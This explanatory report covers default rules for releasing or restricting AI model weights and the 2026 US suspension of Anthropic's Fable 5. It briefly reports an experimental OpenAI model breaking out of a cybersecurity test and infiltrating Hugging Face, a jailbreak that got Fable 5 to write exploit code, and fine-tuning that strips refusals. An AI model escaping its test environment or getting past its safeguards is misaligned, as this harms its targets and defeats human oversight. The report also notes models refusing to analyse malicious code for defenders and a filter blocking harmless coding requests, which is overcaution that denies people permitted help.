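# Default rules for releasing or restricting powerful AI models, and where exceptions should be specified

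## What it means to release or restrict an AI model

After training an AI model, a company must decide who else may use it and in what form. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the model as a file that anyone may download. Much of the policy debate about this choice concerns one component of the model, its weights.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights hold what the model has learned, and learning it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI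 released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which is far too big for a home computer's memory but fits on a cluster of servers that people can rent.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without asking its maker, and can also change it. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, but someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests for malware. Such refusals are a safeguard, which is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. If a safeguard is part of the weights, anyone who has the weights can alter it.

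An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Newspapers often call these models "open source", which overstates how much most developers release. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a service it controls.

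### The range of release options

There are several steps between keeping an AI model completely secret and publishing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them on a scale of six levels, and later writers have divided the scale into more or fewer. Five steps are enough to show where control passes from one party to another.

| Step | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do | Example |
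|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a description | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted partners | Use of the model, after approval | Choose users, monitor them, revoke access, fix faults, withdraw the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public service | Use of the model through an app or a software connection | Monitor users, ban accounts, fix faults, withdraw the model | Midjourney |
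| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | Set licence terms, offer newer versions | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | A copy, plus the means to rebuild it | Set licence terms, offer newer versions | BLOOM |

When a developer keeps a model for internal use, no one else can study it. Outsiders see only the samples the developer chooses to show and may not know that the model exists.

A developer can release a model to vetted partners while keeping it from the general public. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered the model's hacking abilities too strong for a wide release and wanted to give organisations time to improve their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Solaiman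 points out that approved users can share passwords or screens, and that restrictions on access become unreliable if partners receive the weights themselves, since they can send the file to others.

Anyone who signs up can use a public service, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Every request still passes through computers that the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, in which the developer can enforce its rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. The developer can also fix a fault for all users at once by changing the copy on its own servers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

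Developers can build safeguards into the service as well as the model. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the service passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic built Fable 5 on Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and kept Mythos 5 itself for approved organisations. The same underlying model can therefore be at two steps of the scale at once.

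Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it without sending requests through the developer's computers. The developer cannot see what they ask, trace abuse to its source or ban anyone. It can filter requests and ban accounts on its own public service for the same model, but those controls don't apply to downloaded copies. Its only remaining control over those copies is the licence, which is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military purposes that the licence forbade.

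Publishing the data and code as well lets outsiders learn a good deal more, since they can examine what the model learned from and try to reproduce it, but it gives the developer no extra control. Most of the groups that have done this had openness as a founding aim. One example is BigScience, the collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that built BLOOM, though BLOOM's licence still restricts some uses.

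Developers can also move a model along the scale over time through a staged release, widening access in steps and checking for problems between steps. In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in order of increasing size over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted service before the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

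### Why published weights cannot come back

A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off the service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain permission before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models, and because no customer had a copy, the public had no access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut off access to them. It can delete the file from its own site, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users. But every earlier download is a complete, working model that its owner can store, run offline or upload somewhere else. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model was pulled after people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material, but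 it still circulates widely.

Fixing a released model is difficult for the same reason. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old version.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. For this reason, Seger and colleagues recommended that some highly capable models not be opened, "at least not initially", expecting that better safeguards and a better-prepared society might make publication safe later. In the meantime, people who would have used the weights go without them. Theft can also take the decision away from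 the developer, since stolen weights are no easier to recall than published ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Defaults, exceptions and triggers

Companies and governments cannot work out from scratch how to treat every model, so they tend to use a default rule, which sets what happens to a model unless someone shows that it is a special case. In a public library, for example, the default is that readers may take books home, and the exception is that rare books must stay in the reading room. The librarian needs a way to check which books are rare, so the library counts a book as rare if it was printed before 1850. The printing date is the trigger, the measurable fact that determines whether the exception applies.

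An archive might own the same books but have the opposite default and lend nothing unless it was printed after 1850. The two institutions would treat most books the same way. They would differ on a book with a missing title page that nobody can date, which the library would lend and the archive would keep.

A default of openness would let developers publish model weights except, for example, when a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. That exception might depend on a score on a specified test or a finding about marginal risk, which is the added risk from a release given what people can already do with existing models and tools. A default of restriction would keep weights private except for models that meet a safety standard.

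Discussions of openness often confuse a developer's default with a legal default. A developer's default is what the company normally does with a new model, while a legal default is what the state allows any company to do unless a special rule applies. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. The leading companies were largely free to publish their models and mostly chose not to, so the fact that American models are closed is poor evidence of a legal ban. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that these companies hold back even their older models, partly for fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate a better one.

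The release of open models in China does not prove that developers there have a settled legal right to publish them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that developers would be forced to stop, but the releases have continued. Government support has played a substantial part in them, and Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, see no guarantee that this support will last.

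Law can also be stricter than a developer's own choice, as when the Commerce Department stopped a service that Anthropic wanted to sell. And governments can apply pressure without making a rule. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners that same June. However, it said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

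### Practice in late 2026

Developers' release practices differ largely by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other leading Chinese developers have mostly published theirs. *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) links the Chinese strategy to smaller budgets, scarce chips and a drive for rapid adoption. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The closed American models are still more capable. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best public one, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 points on a composite index of benchmarks and the leading Chinese model,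 Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Both patterns are now weakening. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and the American firms Nvidia and Reflection released open models for businesses in October 2026, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported. In December, DeepSeek set safety conditions on publishing its most capable weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

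### The benefits and dangers people see in open weights

Supporters of open weights usually argue first that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders scrutinise it. Anyone with the hardware can test the model for bugs and biases, and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, without the developer's approval. Some research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability research, which tries to work out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour, often requires them because an API returns little more than the model's answers.

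Open weights also help people whose legitimate work triggers a model's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, which first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Publishing a model also protects privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run a downloaded copy on its own machines and send no records to an outside company. Any cloud company can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute expects competition among hosts to push the price towards the bare cost of computing. Communities can adapt the model to a language that large developers neglect, and users abroad need not depend on a supplier whose model could suddenly become unavailable, as Fable 5 did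 for nearly three weeks.

Critics warn most about misuse. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and one person who does this can upload the result for others to download. Seger and colleagues worried in particular about models that could help non-experts obtain biological weapons or give attackers new ways to break into computer systems. Transformer reported that by December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop bioweapons. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes money and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

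Accidents are possible too. A business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in a popular open model passes into the products that other companies build on it. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction) from their list because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a closed release does. The other dangers are harder to manage because publication cannot be undone. If testers miss a harmful ability and somebody finds it a month after publication, the developer can warn people but cannot remove the ability from copies already downloaded.

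## How a default assigns the burden of proof and the cost of mistakes

Tests do not always settle whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a blog post from that year, starts from this uncertainty. Because Opus 4 was a closed model, Anthropic could add safeguards and monitor its use. A developer with equally unclear results would not have these options if it published its model's weights.

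When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, a default of openness lets the developer publish the weights because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, while a default of restriction forbids publication because nobody has shown that it is safe. The two defaults differ in who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce the evidence and to lose if it is inconclusive.

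Writers on AI policy assign the burden of proof differently. Özcan and colleagues hold that a developer must not release a model it cannot release safely, so the developer has to show that release is safe. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, would permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce, which leaves the regulator to prove the danger.

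A rule also needs a standard of proof, meaning how much evidence is enough, and that standard can make a default much stricter or looser than its name suggests. Suppose experts estimate a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. Under a default of restriction, the developer can still publish the model easily if it only has to show that the model is more likely safe than not. Under a default of openness, a regulator can still stop the model if it may block any model with at least a 1% chance of danger.

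### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can mistakenly publish a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. If the tests stay the same, a stricter rule leads developers to publish fewer dangerous models but withhold more safe ones.

People notice a dangerous release more easily than a needless restriction. If criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital, the hospital knows when it happened and how much money it lost, patients can complain, and journalists can name the company that released the model. If a company withholds a safe model, a clinic that would have adapted it to a local language carries on as before, and nobody there knows what they missed. Withholding the model also prevents people from building up a record of safe use that might prove the decision wrong. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to lean towards withholding, a tendency that critics of drug regulators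 have long complained about.

Most evidence about the benefits comes from published models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's open models and 160,000 of Alibaba's, according to AI Frontiers. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones. Neither figure would exist if the developers had withheld the weights. When Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, people could for once see a benefit that a ban on publication would have prevented.

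The danger of a release can also go unnoticed. Investigators may never connect a fraud or a piece of malware to a downloaded model. A model that could help someone start a pandemic looks harmless as long as nobody tries, so a few years without known harm are weak evidence that its release was safe.

A company bears only part of the loss when it wrongly releases or wrongly restricts a model. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that ignores some of the harm to wider society or captures a disproportionate share of the gains, and so moves faster than society would want. A developer that sells access to a closed model may instead be too reluctant to publish its weights, since doing so would give its customers a substitute.

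### What waiting is worth

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer unsure about a model may do better to wait and learn more. In the 1970s, economists studying forests worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible decision.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty should affect decisions of this kind. Their example, recounted by Sunstein (2008) in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much each use is worth. If the authority preserves the forest and later learns that few people care about it, it can still log, but it cannot undo the logging if it learns that many people cared. Comparing only the average values of timber and recreation ignores this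 difference, so Arrow and Fisher argued that the authority should also count the lost option as a cost of logging.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. This planner ignores the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

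Fisher later set out three conditions for this value to exist, which Sunstein quotes. Costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. Publishing a powerful model's weights clearly meets the first and third conditions, but whether it meets the second depends on what people do during the delay. A company may learn a lot about a model if it spends six months testing it, but very little if it only waits.

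The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to fell a forest or publish a file. Economists have disputed how far it extends to choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but that it fails if people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another.

Sunstein also points out that delay is irreversible too, which is a problem for anyone who treats irreversibility as a reason for caution. If a government postpones an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Precaution can create a new permanent risk, as when a country burns less coal and builds more nuclear plants. "Everything depends on the likelihood and magnitude of the losses on all sides", he concludes. For an AI model, the losses from delay come quickly, because a better model may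 replace it within a year.

Waiting also leaves some questions unanswered. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, with learning by doing, in which people discover its effects by using it on a growing scale, at the risk of spreading something dangerous that can't be recalled. In their model, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A staged release follows this pattern until the developer releases the weights. Releasing them replaces controlled access with unlimited copying in one step, so any cautious learning from use has to happen beforehand, through vetted partners or a public service.

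### A worked example

An invented example puts these costs on one scale. A developer has a model that will be useful for 12 months, until something better replaces it. Publishing it now would bring 30 units of benefit, spread evenly over the year. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause 1,000 units of harm. On average, publishing now is worth:

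30 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 10

The developer could instead spend two months on a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It will publish the model if it passes and withhold it if it fails. The delay leaves 25 units of benefit. The chance that the model is safe and passes is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes anyway is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. Testing first is therefore worth:

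25 × (0.882 + 0.004) − (0.004 × 1,000) ≈ 18

Testing first yields 8 units more than publishing immediately, and all of the gain comes from the information. If the developer waited two months without testing and then published, it would get 25 − 20 = 5. Since the delay alone reduces the value by 5 units, the test is worth about 13.

Testing still leaves some mistakes. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe, and the test flags 16 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. Its developer can truthfully say that it is probably harmless, but publishing it would still be a bad bet, because the expected harm is about 140 units and the benefit is only 25.

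If *p* is the chance of danger, publishing now is worth 30 − 1,000*p* and testing first is worth 22.5 − 217.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is just under 1%. Below that level, the developer should publish at once. Above about 10%, testing first has a negative value, so the developer should withhold the model even if it passes.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

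| Input | Value in the example | Publishing now is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 2% | Below about 1% |
| Harm if dangerous | 1,000 units | Below about 490 units |
| Benefit over 12 months | 30 units | Above about 61 units |
| Length of the test | 2 months | Above about 5.7 months |
| Dangerous models caught | 80% | Below about 38% |
| Safe models flagged | 10% | Above about 43% |

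The test could miss more than half of the dangerous models and still be worth running. The decision to run it is more sensitive to the chance of danger, the size of the harm and the size of the benefit. It would reverse if either the chance of danger or the harm were slightly less than half as large, or if the benefit were slightly more than twice as large. People disagree about these quantities by much more than a factor of two. Someone who expects 300 units of harm should publish now, while someone who expects 10,000 should not publish at all.

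Nobody knows these inputs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that estimating how a release will change risk is complex and depends on context, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The test's accuracy is uncertain too, because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns, people can improve a model after release until it does things its evaluators never saw. The inputs can also change during the test. If a rival publishes a similar model, withholding the developer's model prevents less harm and releasing it adds less benefit.

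The method involves a judgement, because under averaging a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units counts as no worse than a certain loss of 20. A society that particularly fears disasters it could not recover from might accept a certain loss much larger than 20 to avoid that chance.

### Defaults that make people disclose what they know

A developer knows what data went into its model and how the model scored on internal tests, but the regulator often does not. The default affects who has a reason to share such information.

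The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed this idea for contracts in 1989. A contract cannot cover every event, so courts fill the gaps with default rules. The natural choice is the rule that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default" instead, a rule that one party dislikes and must reveal information to escape. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) notes that major scholars have since argued about which rules, if any, qualify.

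The usual illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits it had no reason to expect. Under that rule, a miller with a lot at stake has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

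A default of restriction puts similar pressure on an AI developer that wants to publish its model, since it must produce its evidence first. Under a default of openness, the developer can publish and say nothing, and the regulator has to build a case from outside. But restriction puts no pressure on a company that is content to keep its model closed. The Manhattan Institute proposes rewarding such companies with protection from antitrust law, which AI laboratories want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would promise to release capable open-weight models on a schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

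A default of openness can lead governments to disclose information. If secret intelligence convinces an agency that a model is dangerous, the agency must present some of that evidence before it can restrict the model. Under a default of restriction, the agency could say nothing, and the model would stay restricted if the developer failed to prove it safe.

Neither rule guarantees that developers will disclose what they know. Ayres and Gertner showed that an informed party may keep quiet and accept a bad default if speaking up would let the other side charge it more. A developer might similarly choose not to publish a model rather than reveal embarrassing test results. Releasing a model also differs from making an ordinary contract because the people whom a dangerous model would hurt had no part in the bargain, so a rule that suits the developer and its customers may not suit those people.

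### The case for default openness

AI Frontiers argues that a risk depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and also on how confident anyone can be in those two estimates. It points out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found experts widely divided over loss of control and called AI's real-world effect on pandemic risk unclear. People would not accept limits on electricity or the web based on such evidence. In the worked example, the 2% is only a guess, and a regulator allowed to act on guesses can justify withholding almost any model by imagining a large enough harm.

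The commentary adds that a developer's safeguards are one defence among several. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and firms that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who gets dangerous ingredients. As these defences improve, a dangerous model can do less harm, so there is less benefit in withholding it.

AI Frontiers concedes that published models may be impossible to withdraw, and it would accept a legal duty to obtain an outside evaluation before release and to document the decision. It could therefore accept the two-month test in the example, but it objects to withholding a model when the test is inconclusive.

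One of its premises in August 2025 was that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, which is now hard to assume. Eight months later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. In September 2026 the company reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models, however, and could gain from such warnings.

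The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 that government restriction is currently a greater danger than open models, because officials could favour one kind of product over another, hold back American competitors and interfere with access to information. The public's loss of access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks lends some support to the worry about official power. Cato treats safety less thoroughly, giving no estimate of the harm it discounts and not discussing the fact that publishing a model is permanent. It also wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out.

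Supporters of openness also worry about concentrated power. If the strongest models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them and on what terms. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism", with workers and small businesses renting essential tools from a handful of owners. Elizabeth Seger was the lead author of the 2023 paper that recommended keeping some models closed, but *Media Monitor* reports that she sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models.

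*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends the argument to countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and the United States has roughly three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so they can either download one or depend on a foreign supplier.

A calculation for a single model leaves out the harm from concentrated power. Withholding one model barely changes the balance of power, but a default applies to every model. Ten years of closed frontier models might give a few firms a position that nobody could easily undo, in which case excessive caution would itself have caused irreversible harm.

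Open weights would not solve the problem alone. AI Frontiers accepts that only a few rich firms may be able to train frontier models, and may share them only for a time. Gomes also argues that restriction would drive people towards models that nobody monitors. Much of the evidence for this concerns hardware, such as a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. That evidence shows that people evade export controls on chips, but not how many would seek out forbidden weights.

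### The case for default restriction above some capability

Few supporters of restriction want it for every model. They propose a capability threshold above which the developer keeps the weights private unless it can show that publishing them is safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. For less capable models, it would have developers weigh the costs and benefits of publication without committing to openness in advance.

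Seger and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2023, when, they said, models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They compared AI with ordinary open-source software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for flaws and the maintainers can fix them. Seger and colleagues expected releasing models to increasingly favour attackers as the models grew more capable. An attacker can remove a model's safeguards and train in new abilities, while researchers take a long time to find a model's flaws and often have no simple way to fix them.

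They also argued that developers can deliver many of the benefits of openness through alternatives such as special access for researchers and auditors. If so, only the extra benefit of publication should count in its favour. If a public service and a research programme together provided 20 of the 30 units in the worked example, publishing now would add 10 units of benefit against 20 of expected harm, for a loss of 10, while testing first would still be worth about 3. Seger and colleagues admit that these alternatives have shortcomings, and Hugging Face found one when commercial models refused to analyse the code used to attack it.

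*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates how many more people would die if models that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons were published instead of kept closed behind good safeguards. The estimate is perhaps 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of these come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the author thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

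An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher figure would require a larger increase or pandemics worse than COVID-19. The author says the estimate depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist, which nobody knows. One reader thought 0.1% was too low, and another pointed out that terrorists rarely attempt the most destructive attacks already available to them.

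At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cause a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, publication would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release would, and the author doubts that it could. On these figures alone, the developer should withhold the weights.

The author nevertheless advises people mainly concerned about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, not to campaign against such releases. Open weights help outside researchers work on preventing a takeover and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing those deaths by one part in ten thousand would save 160,000 lives in expectation, which is more than the expected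 deaths from a year of open releases.

Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even confirm that it was positive. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. The author accepts that the benefit is uncertain and would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. The author calls publication at this level "a large tax in blood" and does not endorse it, but asks developers who publish anyway to test for the danger and remove virology data from the training material, which might cut the risk to a half or a third.

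The author expects the risks of publishing a model to outweigh the benefits at higher levels of capability. Examples include a model that makes AI research significantly faster, perhaps by speeding up improvements in algorithms by half, and a model that can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Models that significantly speed up research into new bioweapons would probably also be too dangerous to publish, though the author is less certain about those.

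## General rules compared with case-by-case decisions

Whichever default a government chooses, officials have to decide which models are exceptions. They can set rules for all models in advance, or they can judge each model when it is due for release.

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, and a standard, whose content an official or judge settles when applying it. The library with the 1850 cut-off has a rule. If it instead told its librarians to keep back any book "too valuable to lend", it would have a standard, because nobody would know exactly which books that covered until a librarian judged each one.

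An AI law could take either form. A rule might forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that scores above 80% on a named hacking test. A standard might forbid them to publish the weights of any model that poses "an unacceptable risk to national security". (Engineers use the word differently. A technical standard is a published specification, and it usually works like a rule.)

### When a rule is worth writing

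Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Before officials can write a rule, they have to work out what the law should require, which takes research and argument. They can write a standard in a sentence, but then someone has to do the research whenever a case comes up. Part of that cost falls on the people who must obey the law, since a company planning a release has to predict how an official will apply the standard, or pay lawyers to do so. Rules are therefore better when similar cases come up often, and standards are better when cases are rare or very different from one another.

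Suppose a rule for AI releases takes 300 more staff-days to write than a standard, but saves officials 20 staff-days on each release. The rule makes up the extra drafting time after 300 ÷ 20 = 15 releases. If each developer also saves 10 staff-days per release because it knows in advance what is required, the rule does so after 300 ÷ 30 = 10 releases.

This calculation counts only staff time, but a rule also leads to mistakes. The hacking-test rule would restrict a model whose 85% score comes from being good at finding flaws for defenders to fix, and would allow a model that scores 75% but is very good at breaking into hospital networks. Suppose the rule leads to one more mistake in every 25 releases than officials would have made, and each mistake harms society as much as losing 500 staff-days. The extra mistakes then do harm equal to 20 staff-days per release, which cancels all the staff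 time the rule saved.

Kaplow argues that this problem depends on how simple a law is, not on whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can take account of dozens of facts, while an official applying a standard may consider only one. Drafters who are willing to do the extra work can reduce mistakes by writing a more detailed rule, but they cannot include a fact that nobody knows yet.

Fast-moving technology makes that limit more serious and causes rules to go out of date sooner. If eight models a year need a decision, the rule takes almost two years to save officials as much time as they spent writing it. If new models make its hacking test useless after one year, the rule will have saved only 160 of the 300 staff-days it took to write.

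### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from two companies without a general rule for doing so. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials had until August to set up a classified process for deciding which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

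Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

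Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the licence requirement. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export control bureau can send privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. He cited a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give the claimed risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these legal grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

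It is also doubtful that using a model through a website counts as exporting it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving someone the weights would probably be a release, but a Fable 5 user only sends questions and receives answers. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Harvard essay expects the department to reply that a foreign laboratory could use the answers for distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because, under the same rules, sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

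The reason for the directive emerged later. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

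Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, gave the government's fullest public defence in July, in testimony to a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). A member asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He attributed that kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

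Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, after his department evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

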